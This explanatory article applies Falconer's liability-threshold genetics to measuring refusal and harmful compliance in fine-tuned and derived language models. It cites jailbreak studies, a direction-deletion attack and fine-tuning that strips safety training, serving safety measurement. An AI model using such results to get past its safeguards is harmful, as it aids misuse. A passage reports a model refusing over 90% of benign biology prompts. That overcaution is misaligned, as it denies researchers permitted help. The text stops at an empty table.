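# Liability-threshold models for refusal and other yes-or-no behaviors in derived AI models

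## Refusal as a yes-or-no trait, and the idea of an underlying liability

A liability-threshold model is a statistical model for traits that an individual either has or lacks, such as club foot or an extra toe. It assumes that every individual has some level of an unobserved, continuous quantity called the liability, and that the trait appears when the liability exceeds a fixed threshold. Geneticists developed the model in the twentieth century to estimate how much heredity contributes to such traits, because their usual methods required traits that vary by degree, like height.

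AI language models now produce the same kind of data. A model either refuses a harmful request or complies, and researchers report the percentage of requests with which it complied. Developers also make many models by training existing ones further, so models have something like parents and siblings. This raises the questions of how much of the variation in refusal among related models comes from their ancestry, and whether raw percentages are the right measure for comparing them.

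### Refusal, jailbreaks and judges

Companies that build chat assistants use safety training to teach language models to decline requests for things like weapon instructions or fake news. An answer that declines is a refusal, and one that fulfils a harmful request is harmful compliance. A jailbreak is a prompt or technical manipulation that gets a safety-trained model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a ready-made template, while others append a string of characters found by automated search. Red teaming is the practice of attacking models to find such weaknesses. Researchers usually summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, which Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) define in *What Counts as Attack Success?* as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful.

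A single answer is weak evidence about a model, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at temperatures from zero to one. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict from the full set only 92.5% of the time.

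Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, researchers repeat the prompt and measure how often the model complies. One request for copyrighted material in Larsen's data drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, a compliance rate of 35%. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, likewise collected 20 answers to each prompt from each of their models, discarded the incoherent ones and calculated the share that did not refuse. Averaging over all prompts gives a rate for the whole model.

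Studies also count in other ways, and the choice matters a good deal at low rates. *Mood Matters* (2026) treats an attack as successful if at least one of ten answers complied. If a model had an independent 2% chance of complying in each answer to every prompt, this method would give a success rate of about 18%, compared with 2% when each answer is counted separately.

Researchers seldom rely on human readers when they have as many answers to label as the 70,080 in Larsen's study. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers from two jailbroken Llama models. All eight judged 918 of the answers to be failed attacks and 10 to be successful. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that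 a human annotator had counted as successful attacks. For Llama-3-8B, one of the two models, the judges' estimates of the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the annotator's was 5.0%. That annotator was one of the authors working alone, so the 5.0% is a reference point more than a true value. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges, tested against 6,442 human-verified samples, were on average only slightly better than chance at evaluating adversarial attacks.

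Some of this is error, but some of it arises because failing to refuse is different from doing harm. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama-3 for fake news, one answer was an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two others took it for parody. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates because models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. *Mood Matters* counts an answer only if it is labeled both compliant and harmful. A harmful-compliance rate therefore depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model, and two rates are comparable only if the prompts and the judge are the same.

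### Models with ancestors

Training a language model from scratch takes vast amounts of text and computing power, so most developers start from an existing one, called the base model. In fine-tuning, they continue its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In merging, they combine the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. *Model Merging* (2026) states that these models must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base model. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model and learns to imitate it.

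All of these procedures produce derived models, though the term's use varies in borderline cases. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights; sharing architecture or code is not enough. A distilled student can start from unrelated weights and so fall outside that definition. But it still learns its behavior from the teacher, so researchers studying inherited behavior have reason to include it.

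The resulting families are large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descent of models among the 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the main public repository. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them just compressed copies. Laufer and colleagues used methods from evolutionary biology to compare the models' descriptive text, such as licences and language tags. They found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, but that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more alike than parent and child, the reverse of what one would expect in ordinary asexual reproduction. The researchers attribute this pattern to rapid changes in consistent directions, since many developers alter the same things. Their comparison doesn't show whether refusal also runs in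 families.

Someone who has tested a base model would want to know how well the results predict the behavior of its descendants. Fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a standard method of fine-tuning on harmful examples pushed attack success above 70% and refusal below 30% on all three benchmarks for one model. But a large average change does not show whether descendants keep their relative positions. If every model in a collection becomes more likely to comply, those from a cautious base may still be the most cautious.

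### Heritability and Wright's guinea pigs

In genetics, heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is due to inherited differences between its members. Falconer (1965), in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, used the word strictly, for the part of the variation that comes from the average effects of genes taken one at a time. He used "degree of genetic determination" for the total effect of genes, including their interactions. Both measures describe differences within a group, and neither applies to a single individual. A group's average can also change when heritability is high. Human height has a heritability of around 0.8, yet people grew much taller over the past century and a half as diets and medicine improved.

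Under this definition, the heritability of refusal is zero among a hundred models that developers fine-tuned directly from one base. The tendency to refuse may come from that base in all of them, but they have no differences in ancestry to account for their differences in behavior. Heritability can be above zero only in a collection with models from several bases, and its value depends on which bases are included.

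This sort of accounting is easier for a trait that comes in degrees, like height, than for one like the number of toes. Guinea pigs normally have three toes on each hind foot, but some have a fourth, and in 1934 the American geneticist Sewall Wright published a study of how the extra toe is inherited. He worked with inbred strains, whose members are genetically almost identical. Several of his strains bred true for three toes and looked alike in this respect. But when Wright crossed each of them to the same four-toed strain, the share of four-toed young differed greatly from cross to cross.

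If "three-toed" had been a single hereditary condition, the crosses should have given similar results. Wright concluded that the strains differed in some continuous tendency toward the extra toe, which formed only when the tendency passed a certain point. The pure three-toed strains were all below that point, some just below and others far below, and the difference showed only when a cross raised the tendency in the offspring. Visscher and Wray (2016), in *Concepts and Misconceptions about the Polygenic Additive Model Applied to Disease*, credit him with the first threshold model of this kind.

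Only part of the tendency was inherited. Animals within a single inbred strain could have different toes despite having nearly identical genes. The review *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* recounts that Wright attributed this mostly to the environment, including an animal's position in the uterus and its blood supply before birth, and also to what he called chance. Heritability is close to zero within such a strain, even though there were clear inherited differences between strains.

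### A curve and a cut-off

Falconer extended the idea to human disease and established the term "liability." He chose it over "susceptibility" because he wanted a word that covers outside circumstances as well as inborn tendency. For an infectious disease, liability includes a person's exposure to the infection. For a language model, it would combine the tendencies in the model's weights with the wording of the prompt and the randomness of sampling. Higher liability then means the model complies more readily with a harmful request.

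A graph of the model has liability on the horizontal axis and a bell-shaped normal curve showing how many individuals have each value, with most near the average and few at the extremes. A vertical line to the right of the peak marks the threshold. Only individuals to the right of the line have the trait. The area under the curve beyond the line is the incidence, the share of the group that has the trait.

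Falconer's drawing has two such curves, equally wide, one above the other, with the threshold running through both. In the upper group 5% of people have the disease, and in the lower group 20%. Because the threshold is the same for both groups, the lower curve must sit further to the right. According to a table of the normal distribution, the average person in the upper group lies 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold, and the average person in the lower group 0.8. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread; about two thirds of a normal population lies within one of the average.) Falconer's method for estimating heritability starts from the gap between the two curves, with the upper one representing the general population and the lower one relatives of patients.

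The probit function converts a percentage into such a distance. An incidence of 50% has a probit of 0 because the average lies on the threshold. At 16% the probit is about -1, at 2.3% about -2, and at 0.1% about -3. These steps in liability are nearly equal, but the steps in percentage points shrink from 34 to about 14 to about 2. Statisticians call this compression near zero a floor effect.

Falconer thought the bell shape assumes less than it may seem to. Nobody can measure liability, so calling it normal only means choosing a scale on which it would be normal. He did exclude cases where liability jumps, as with a disease caused by a single major gene. A likely counterpart in AI models is an attack, tested by Wan and colleagues, that deletes a single direction from a model's internal activity. Depending on the judge and the model, it succeeded 58 to 91 percentage points more often than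 the appended character strings did. In a collection that mixes ordinary fine-tuned models with models altered in this way, the distribution of liability might have two humps instead of forming a single bell curve. Comparing groups also requires assuming that their curves are equally wide, which Falconer called unavoidable. Visscher and Wray describe the threshold model as only one of many that could link numerous small causes to a yes-or-no outcome, but they add that replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve familiar from epidemiology makes little difference to the results.

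In the toe example, the threshold is a property of the animal, but for language models it depends partly on the judge. One judge in the study by Wan and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The corresponding probits are -1.69 and -2.23, so for the same answers, the stricter rule has the same effect as moving the whole curve down by about half a standard deviation.

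Falconer remarked that doctors can sometimes grade patients by the severity of their symptoms but cannot grade healthy people by how healthy they are. Refusals are similarly hard to grade. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, the other 98% of its answers look alike, and the rate doesn't show how close any of them came to compliance. The 2% may come from a few weakly guarded topics, with the remaining refusals secure. In Larsen's tests, copyright requests drew compliance 45.9% of the time, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts produced seriously unstable answers. Under the threshold model, by contrast, a 2% rate means that average liability is 2.05 standard deviations below the threshold and many requests are not far below it. Fine-tuning that raised liability by one standard deviation would then increase the rate to nearly 15%.

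## Falconer's method: from two incidences to a heritability

A disease that runs in families is more common among patients' relatives than in the general population, but the size of the excess is a poor guide to how heritable the disease is. Falconer illustrated this with three diseases, each with a heritability of 50%. The first affects 0.1% of the population and 1% of patients' parents, siblings and children. The second affects 1% and 5%, and the third 10% and 20%. Close relatives have ten times the usual risk of the rarest disease and twice the usual risk of the most common, yet the difference in percentage points is smallest for the rarest and largest for the most common. Falconer's method gives a heritability of 50% from each pair of incidences.

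The same difficulty arises with language models. Suppose 1% of the models in a collection comply with some harmful request, but the rate is 5% among models that share a base with a complying model. The fivefold difference shows that compliance clusters in families, but not how much of the variation in liability comes from ancestry.

### Deriving the formula

Falconer's two curves give half of the calculation, the gap between the average liabilities of the general population and patients' relatives. The population average lies x_g standard deviations below the threshold and the relatives' average lies x_r below it, so the gap is x_g − x_r. Each distance is the probit of that group's incidence without its minus sign.

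This gap has to be judged against how far the patients' own liability is above average. Falconer compared this to a selection experiment. A cattle breeder picks the heaviest animals as parents, measures how far they exceed the herd average, and then measures how far their offspring exceed it. If the parents were 40 kilograms above average and the offspring are 10 above, the offspring have kept a quarter of the advantage. In a disease study, the patients correspond to the selected parents because their liability is above the threshold, and their relatives' raised liability corresponds to the offspring's extra weight.

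Nobody can put patients on a scale and read off their liability, but the normal curve determines their average. It lies a standard deviations above the population mean, where

a = z / q.

The average liability of patients is z/q standard deviations above the population mean, where q is the incidence in the population and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. Multiplying each liability by the height of the curve there and adding up everything beyond the threshold gives z. Dividing by q, the share of people beyond the threshold, gives the average. At an incidence of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the average patient is 2.67 above it, so most patients are only slightly past the threshold.

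Dividing the relatives' excess by the patients' excess gives

b = (x_g − x_r) / a.

The regression coefficient b is the amount by which relatives' average liability rises for each unit by which the patients' average exceeds the population's. If liability has the same variance in both groups, b is also the correlation in liability between a patient and a relative.

The last step turns resemblance into heritability:

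h² = b / r.

h² is the traditional symbol for heritability, and r is the coefficient of relationship, the fraction of genes that two relatives share by descent. It equals 1/2 for a parent, child or full sibling, 1/4 for an uncle or niece, and 1/8 for a first cousin. The formula works because the additive genetic part of the variance, V_A, makes relatives alike in proportion to the genes they share, so their covariance is r × V_A. Dividing by the total variance V_P gives b = r × V_A / V_P, and V_A / V_P is the heritability. When r is 1/2, the heritability is therefore twice b.

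For the two incidences in Falconer's drawing, 5% and 20%, the tables give x_g = 1.645, x_r = 0.842 and a = 2.063, so b is 0.39. If the second group consists of patients' siblings, heritability is 78%.

The two curves must be equally wide because otherwise their averages have no common unit. Falconer also listed signs of a major gene, a case his method excludes. A recessive gene would make the heritability estimate from siblings much higher than the one from parents or children. With a dominant gene, the only sign might be a heritability too high to believe.

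### Kidney stones

Falconer's first worked example was kidney stones, using data that M. G. McGeown had published in 1960. McGeown asked patients about their parents, siblings and children, and asked the same questions of controls without kidney stones, matched to the patients by sex and age. The disease had affected 6 of the controls' 1,473 relatives (0.41%) and 36 of the patients' 1,437 relatives (2.5%).

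The controls' relatives stand in for the general population, so x_g becomes x_c, the corresponding distance for them. The tables give x_c = 2.646, x_r = 1.959 and a = 2.960. Using controls also requires a small correction. McGeown had chosen them for not having the disease, which puts their average liability slightly below that of the population, and their relatives' a little below it too. To allow for this, Falconer multiplied the result by p, the unaffected share of the population:

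b = p (x_c − x_r) / a = 0.99593 × (2.646 − 1.959) / 2.960 = 0.231.

Doubling gives a heritability of 46%. The correction lowers this estimate by only about a fifth of a percentage point because the disease is so rare.

The standard error is 9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 64%. The interval is wide for a study of nearly 3,000 relatives because precision depends mainly on the number of people who have the disease. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the controls' relatives, only six of whom had it. A group with no cases is worse, because an incidence of zero corresponds to no finite distance from the threshold. In Falconer's club foot data, none of the 187 female relatives of male patients had the condition. He had to leave that group out, and he warned that this raised his combined estimate, which was 70%. Researchers who tested well-guarded language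 models with a small set of prompts would have the same problem.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to predict an incidence from a heritability. Falconer imagined a woman whose sister had a son with club foot, and who wanted to know the risk to a son of her own. The boys would be first cousins, so b should be one eighth of 70%, or 0.0875. Solving for x_r gives an incidence of 0.39%, about 1 in 250, compared with roughly 1 in 600 for boys in general. The same heritability can be used for other kinds of relatives that nobody has surveyed, provided that the resemblance between relatives is genetic.

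Besides genes, families often share diets, homes and infections, and b includes any resemblance these produce. Falconer acknowledged that shared surroundings could account for some or even all of an estimate. In a review written a decade later, *Multifactorial Models for Familial Diseases in Man*, Curnow and Smith (1975) complained that researchers very often ignored the problem. They pointed to adoption as one way around it. In a study of schizophrenia that they cite, 8.7% of the biological relatives of adopted patients had the illness, compared with 1.9% of the biological relatives of adopted controls. The figures for adoptive relatives were 2.7% for patients and 3.6% for controls, so sharing a home with a patient did not seem to raise the risk.

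Sibling language models may share an environment in this way when one company fine-tunes them on the same data. A value of b calculated from their failures would then mix the influence of the base model with that of the company.

### When the rarer patients have the riskier relatives

Falconer's formula will nearly always produce a heritability from two incidences, whether or not the liability-threshold model describes the disease correctly, so the 46% for kidney stones is not evidence for the model. Wray and Visscher recount in *Quantitative genetics of binary disease traits* that in 1976 opponents were still dismissing the approach as tautological and untestable. Testing the model requires a disease with more data than the two incidences the formula uses.

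Pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in young babies, is such a disease. It affects about 0.5% of boys and 0.1% of girls, but the British geneticist C. O. Carter had noticed that the relatives of affected girls have it more often than the relatives of affected boys. In his data, 17.07% of the male relatives of female patients had it, compared with 5.03% of the male relatives of male patients.

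A threshold explains this. Girls' average liability lies further below it than boys', so a girl has to be more unusual for her sex to cross it. By the formula for a, the average affected girl is 3.37 standard deviations above the mean for girls, and the average affected boy is 2.89 above the mean for boys. If liability is partly inherited, an affected girl's brothers should on average have inherited more of it than an affected boy's brothers.

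Falconer calculated b separately for each combination of sexes. He compared relatives with the general population of their own sex and used the value of a for the patients' sex.

| Patients | Relatives | Relatives affected | Incidence | b | Heritability (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Male | 16 of 318 | 5.03% | 0.323 | 64% (8) |
| Male | Female | 7 of 326 | 2.15% | 0.369 | 74% (11) |
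| Female | Male | 14 of 82 | 17.07% | 0.483 | 97% (10) |
| Female | Female | 5 of 76 | 6.58% | 0.470 | 94% (13) |

Falconer's method converts incidences that differ eightfold into heritabilities that differ by half. Falconer judged this agreement reasonable and combined the heritabilities, weighted by their precision, into a single estimate of 79%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

That judgment was a little generous. The gap between 64% and 97% is about two and a half times its standard error, and both estimates from female patients are higher than both from male patients. Putting the combined value of b back into the formula gives an incidence of about 11% among male relatives of affected girls and about 8% among male relatives of affected boys. Carter's families showed a much bigger difference in the same direction.

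Later studies have found this pattern, now known as the Carter effect, in some diseases and not in others. For pyloric stenosis, *Familial aggregation and heritability of pyloric stenosis (2010)* followed nearly two million Danish children, of whom 3,362 had surgery for the condition. Estimated heritability was 87%, close to Falconer's figure, but relatives' excess risk did not differ by the sex of the child or of the relative. This casts doubt on the large contrast by sex in the older data. It is weaker evidence against the modest contrast that the formula implies, which would be hard to detect even in a study of this size. Even for all siblings together, the estimated 18.5-fold increase in risk had a confidence interval from 13.7 to 25.1.

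Club foot fits better. *Polygenic threshold model with sex dimorphism in clubfoot inheritance* (Kruse, Dobbs and Gurnett, 2008) studied 97 families with more than one case. The condition is about half as common in girls, and it affected 46% of the siblings of female patients compared with 34% of the siblings of male patients. Choosing families with several cases inflates both percentages, so only the comparison between them is informative. A British study, *Is There Evidence for Aetiologically Distinct Subgroups of Idiopathic Congenital Talipes Equinovarus?*, also found higher risk among the relatives of girls, but noted that some smaller studies had not. Far more boys than girls are diagnosed with autism, but the commentary *Data from the Baby Siblings Research Consortium confirm and specify the nature* reports that large registries in the United States and Europe show no Carter effect.

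The same reasoning leads to a prediction about language models that no published study appears to have tested. Suppose developers fine-tune each of many base models with two recipes, a safer one whose models rarely fail a safety test and a riskier one whose models often do. If descendants inherit liability from their base, a failure under the safer recipe is stronger evidence that the base has high liability. Its other descendants should then fail more often than those of a base whose only known failure came from the riskier recipe. As with pyloric stenosis, the descendants being compared must come from the same recipe.

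### What the shortcut got wrong

Falconer soon withdrew his claim that the assumption of equal spread was unavoidable. *The inheritance of liability to diseases with variable age of onset* (Falconer, 1967) explains that the assumption is "unnecessary" for comparing groups such as boys and girls, and credits Charles Smith with the point. For affected boys and their sisters, the formula expresses the boys' deviation in units of the boys' standard deviation and the sisters' deviation in units of the girls'. The result is a correlation, which has no units, and it is valid even if liability varies more in one sex than in the other.

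The heritability may then also differ between the sexes, and different genes may influence liability in each. Falconer's general expression is b = r × h₁ × h₂ × r_G, where h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation r_G is 1 if the same genes influence liability in both groups and lower if they do not.

Without equal spread, a higher incidence also no longer implies a higher average, because widening the curve pushes more of it past the threshold. If the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same, an incidence of 2.3% rises to 16%. Fine-tuning that made language models more varied could therefore produce more failures without shifting the typical model toward compliance, and the failure rate alone would not distinguish this from a shift in the average.

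The formula still assumed that the liabilities of patients' sisters were normally distributed and varied as much as those of girls in general. Neither assumption can be exactly true. Patients come from the tail of the distribution, so most of their liabilities are just above the threshold, with fewer further out. Their relatives' liabilities share some of this skew and vary slightly less than the population's.

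The error is clearest in identical twins. If heritability were 100%, an affected twin's co-twin would have the same liability and so would always be affected. But the shortcut replaces the co-twins' true distribution, which lies wholly above the threshold, with a full normal curve around the same average, and a good part of that curve falls below the threshold. As a result, the formula gives a heritability of 100% when only about 65% of co-twins have the disease.

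For ordinary relatives, the bias is in the opposite direction. J. H. Edwards, who had alerted Falconer to the problem, published a corrected method in 1969, and Smith (1970), in *Heritability of liability and concordance in monozygous twins*, confirmed it by computer. Smith divided the genetic part of liability into 40 narrow classes, calculated the risk to individuals and to their relatives in each, and added up the results. By this calculation, Falconer's original estimates were about a tenth too low. They were too high only where the correlation between relatives exceeded 0.9, which in practice happens only with identical twins and a very heritable disease.

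The direction switches because of the reduced spread. Siblings' average liability is usually below the threshold, so a narrower curve with the same average leaves fewer of them above it. The average must therefore be higher than the shortcut's estimate to produce the observed number of cases. Co-twins' average can be above the threshold, in which case a narrower curve leaves more of them above it and the average must be lower than the estimate.

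Reich, James and Morris found a simple repair in 1972, which Wray and Visscher set out. In Falconer's symbols, it amounts to solving

x_g − b × a = x_r × √(1 − b² × a × (a − x_g)).

The square root is the relatives' reduced standard deviation, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. For the kidney-stone data, it is 0.97, and the heritability rises from 46% to 50%. The increase is well within the original margin of error, so the correction matters less for small studies like McGeown's than for large ones.

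### The tetrachoric correlation

Edwards's method avoids the problem by considering all pairs of relatives in the population instead of starting from patients. Each pair belongs to one of four groups: both have the disease, only the first has it, only the second has it, or neither does. In 1900 the statistician Karl Pearson showed how to estimate a correlation from a fourfold table of such counts. The result is called a tetrachoric correlation, from the Greek for four.

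One can picture each pair as a point on a graph, with one relative's liability on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. If the liabilities are uncorrelated, the points form a round cloud. The stronger the correlation, the more the cloud stretches into a diagonal oval. A vertical and a horizontal line mark the two thresholds. The incidences determine where these lines go, so only the correlation remains unknown. Raising it moves points into the upper right corner, where both relatives have the disease. The tetrachoric correlation is the value at which that corner holds the observed share of pairs.

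Tables in *The multifactorial model for the inheritance of liability to disease* (Curnow, 1972) provide a check on the shortcut. If a disease has an incidence of 1% and the correlation between siblings is 0.3, a patient's sibling has a 5.56% risk. Falconer's formula gives b = 0.275 for these two incidences instead of 0.3, so it estimates heritability at 55% when the true value is 60%.

The tetrachoric correlation assumes that relatives' liabilities are jointly normal. This is an empirical assumption, because choosing a scale that makes each relative's liability normal does not guarantee that the pairs follow a bivariate normal distribution. As Curnow and Smith pointed out, Falconer's argument that normality is only a choice of scale applies to one person at a time.

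Smith's exact calculations also corrected a common misreading of twin studies, that low agreement between identical twins means low heritability. If a disease affects 1% of people and has a heritability of 50%, only about 13% of affected people's identical twins will have it too, and even at a heritability of 80%, about 37% will. Agreement is low for rare conditions because most patients are barely over the threshold, and a small difference in circumstances leaves the twin below it. Researchers had been puzzled that only 33% of club-foot patients' identical twins had club foot, since data on other relatives suggested a heritability of 60% or more. Smith showed that 33% implies a heritability of 83%, so the twins agreed more than the other data would suggest. When failures are rare, two sibling language models could likewise share most of their liability and still seldom fail on the same occasions.

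### Replacing the cut-off with a curve

Many people find a sharp threshold implausible because it could mean that a person with a liability of 2.32 is certain to stay healthy while another at 2.34 is certain to fall ill. Edwards had proposed that risk rises gradually with liability, but his exponential curve gives probabilities above 1 at high liabilities. He thought such cases were too rare to matter. Curnow and Smith disagreed, because people with very high liability make up a large share of the patients.

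Curnow used an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. Let x be the part of a person's liability that can make relatives alike. The probability of disease is then

S(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. At x = μ the risk is 50%. The number σ sets how gradual the rise is. If σ is 0.5, a person half a unit below μ has a 16% risk and a person half a unit above has an 84% risk. As σ shrinks to zero, the curve becomes a vertical step.

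This is mathematically the same as Falconer's model. If each person's x receives an independent random addition with standard deviation σ, and disease follows whenever the total exceeds μ, then the chance that someone with a given x gets the disease is S(x). Counting the random addition as part of liability, with a sharp threshold, gives the same predictions about families as leaving it out and using a smooth curve. Smith therefore called the abrupt threshold "conceptual rather than real". If x is scaled to have a variance of 1 and is purely genetic, and the random part is purely environmental, heritability is 1 / (1 + σ²). It is 80% when σ is 0.5 and 50% when σ is 1.

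The smooth version suits language models well because researchers can observe the random part directly. When a model in Larsen's tests complied with a request in 7 of 20 answers, the model and the prompt stayed the same and only the sampling varied. On Curnow's account, that model has a fixed x for that prompt, and 35% is an estimate of S(x). No such estimate is possible for a single patient, who either develops pyloric stenosis or doesn't.

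Curnow considered traits that the same individual can show more than once, such as a woman's successive stillbirths. The calculations are the same, but the correlation between repeated observations measures repeatability, which includes the effects of everything lasting about the individual, inherited or not. Twenty answers from one language model likewise show how consistently that model behaves, but finding out how much of that consistency came from its base model requires comparing it with related models.

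Curnow also allowed for curves that start above 0 or level off below 1, but this adds two parameters that would be hard to estimate from disease data. With language models, errors by the judge can make such a curve necessary. If the judge mislabels 1% of refusals as compliance, the measured compliance rate will never fall much below 1%, however low the model's liability.

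## What percentages hide near 0% and 100%

The cumulative normal curve that links liability to compliance rate flattens towards both ends, so the same shift in liability changes the rate less near 0% (a floor effect) and near 100% (a ceiling effect) than in the middle. Raising liability by half a standard deviation takes a model from 1% to 3.4%, from 10% to 21.7%, from 50% to 69.1%, from 90% to 96.3%, or from 99% to 99.8%.

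Ratios distort in the other direction. The same change in liability more than triples a rate that starts at 1%, but raises a rate that starts at 50% by only about two fifths. One developer could report that fine-tuning tripled harmful compliance and another that it added 19 percentage points, even though liability changed by the same amount in both cases.

In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on prompts about biological research, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of benign prompts and 95.3% of dual-use ones, where the answer could also help someone do harm. The paper describes this increase of 3.8 points as nearly flat. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones, a difference of 6 points. In probits, Kimi's difference is 0.30 and GPT-5.5's is 0.15, so Kimi's smaller gap in percentage points is twice as large on the liability scale. Refusing nine in ten benign requests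 is still a problem for biologists, but it does not show that Kimi fails to distinguish risky prompts from benign ones.

### Effects that seem to interact

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Percentages can show an apparent interaction even when the effects add on the liability scale, because the relation between liability and percentage is curved. Suppose a round of fine-tuning and a persuasive rewording of the prompt each raise liability by 0.5, and together raise it by 1. In a model that starts at 1%, either change alone gives 3.4%. Adding the two gains would predict 5.8% for both together, but the actual figure is 9.2%, so the changes appear to reinforce each other. In a model that starts at 90%, adding the gains would predict an impossible 102.5%. The actual figure is 98.9%, so the changes appear to weaken each other.

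Geneticists ran into the same problem with diseases. Visscher and Wray point out that genes whose effects simply add up in liability can appear to interact strongly when researchers score people as 0 or 1. A search for gene interactions in such scores may then find little more than the curve that relates liability to disease risk.

The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion, as Ganzach, Saporta and Weber (2000) found in *Interaction in Linear Versus Logistic Models*. Using data on 5,690 young Americans, they asked whether motivation matters more for high school graduation among people with high or low ability. Among people with low scores on an ability test, 56.9% of the less motivated and 83.4% of the more motivated graduated, a gap of 26.5 points. Among people with high scores, the figures were 81.5% and 98.1%, a gap of 16.6 points. In percentages, motivation mattered more at low ability.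 But the researchers also compared log odds, the natural logarithm of the number who graduated for each person who did not. The gap in log odds was 1.33 at low ability and 2.46 at high ability, so on this scale motivation mattered more at high ability. The same is true in probits, where the gaps are 0.80 and 1.18.

A claim that one base model is more sensitive to fine-tuning than another involves an interaction, so it needs a stated scale. The exception is when the same recipe raises compliance in models from one base and lowers it in models from another, because the effects then have opposite directions on every scale that preserves the order of the rates.

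### The Dempster-Lerner relation

E. R. Dempster and I. M. Lerner published a formula for how heritability changes on the 0–1 scale fifteen years before Falconer's paper. Visscher and Wray trace the theory behind the formula largely to an appendix by Alan Robertson.

The derivation starts by scoring each individual 1 for having the trait and 0 for lacking it, and fitting a straight line that predicts the score from liability. The slope of this line is the covariance of score and liability divided by the variance of liability. The variance is 1, and the covariance is z, the height of the normal curve at the threshold, by the same sum that gave the average liability of Falconer's patients. Genes that raise liability by one unit therefore raise the score by z on average. Variances go with the square of the slope, so inherited variance of h² in liability becomes z²h² in the scores. The scores'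 total variance is q(1 − q), where q is the incidence. Dividing gives

h²(observed scale) = h²(liability scale) × z² / (q(1 − q)).

If heritability is 0.6 on the liability scale, then on the observed scale it is about 0.38 at an incidence of 50%, 0.21 at 10% and 0.04 at 1%, even though inheritance works the same way in all three cases. A researcher who compared raw scores for a common failure and a rare one could easily conclude that ancestry matters for the first and hardly at all for the second.

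Part of the missing heritability appears as interaction between genes. At an incidence of 1%, identical twins whose liabilities correlate at 0.6 have 0–1 scores that correlate at about 0.18. Additive genetic effects account for only 0.04 of that correlation. The remaining 0.14 is also genetic, but it looks like interaction because a straight line is a poor fit near 0% to the curve relating genetic liability to the probability of the trait.

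De Villemereuil, Schielzeth and colleagues (2016), in *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models*, showed that the Dempster-Lerner formula is exact for the threshold model with a normal curve but does not hold for the logistic curve. Even with a normal curve, it is risky to use the formula backwards to estimate heritability on the liability scale. Researchers usually estimate observed-scale heritability from the resemblance between relatives, which includes some of the apparent interaction. In Curnow's example, a disease with an incidence of 1% and a true heritability of 60% affects 5.56% of patients' siblings, so siblings' scores correlate at 0.046. Doubling this correlation and dividing by the Dempster-Lerner factor of 0.072 gives a heritability of 128%.

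Speed and Evans (2023), in *Estimating disease heritability from complex pedigrees allowing for ascertainment and covariates*, found the same failure in simulations using family relationships from the UK Biobank. When incidence was 1% and true heritability was 50% or 80%, methods that converted observed-scale estimates gave, on average, more than twice the correct value. Tetrachoric correlations did not have this bias. The conversion works well only when relatives' liabilities are weakly correlated or the incidence is near 50%. Sibling language models that rarely fail but share most of their liability would meet neither condition.

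### When the same individual can answer many times

A lamb either survives its first winter or doesn't, but each lamb has some underlying chance of surviving. In 3,814 Soay sheep lambs on the Scottish islands of St Kilda, De Villemereuil and colleagues estimated a heritability of 0.112 for the underlying chance and 0.047 for actual survival. The inherited variance was the same for both, but luck roughly doubled the total variance in actual survival, from 0.120 to 0.250.

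Nobody can rerun a lamb's first winter, so the researchers had to infer the lamb's underlying chance from a statistical model. But Larsen directly measured a language model's chance of complying by repeating prompts. This is the main difference between refusal and disease as subjects for Falconer's method.

Repeated sampling removes much of the noise that makes observed-scale heritability so low. For example, a group of models might comply with a prompt in 1% of answers overall, with lasting differences between models making up 60% of the variance in liability and the rest varying from answer to answer. If each model answers once, lasting differences explain about 18% of the variance in the 0–1 results. With 20 answers per model, they explain 81% of the variance in measured compliance rates, and with 100 answers, they explain 96%.

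The Dempster-Lerner correction doesn't apply unchanged to a well-measured rate, because it allows for the noise of single yes-or-no outcomes, and such a rate has very little of that noise left. The relationship between rate and liability is still curved, so a given difference in liability produces a smaller difference in rate near 0% and 100%, however many answers a researcher collects.

### Three invented families

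The following rates are invented. Three base models have two derived models each, and a researcher has measured every model's harmful-compliance rate precisely, using the same prompts and judge.

| Family | Harmful-compliance rates | Gap in percentage points | Probits | Gap in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
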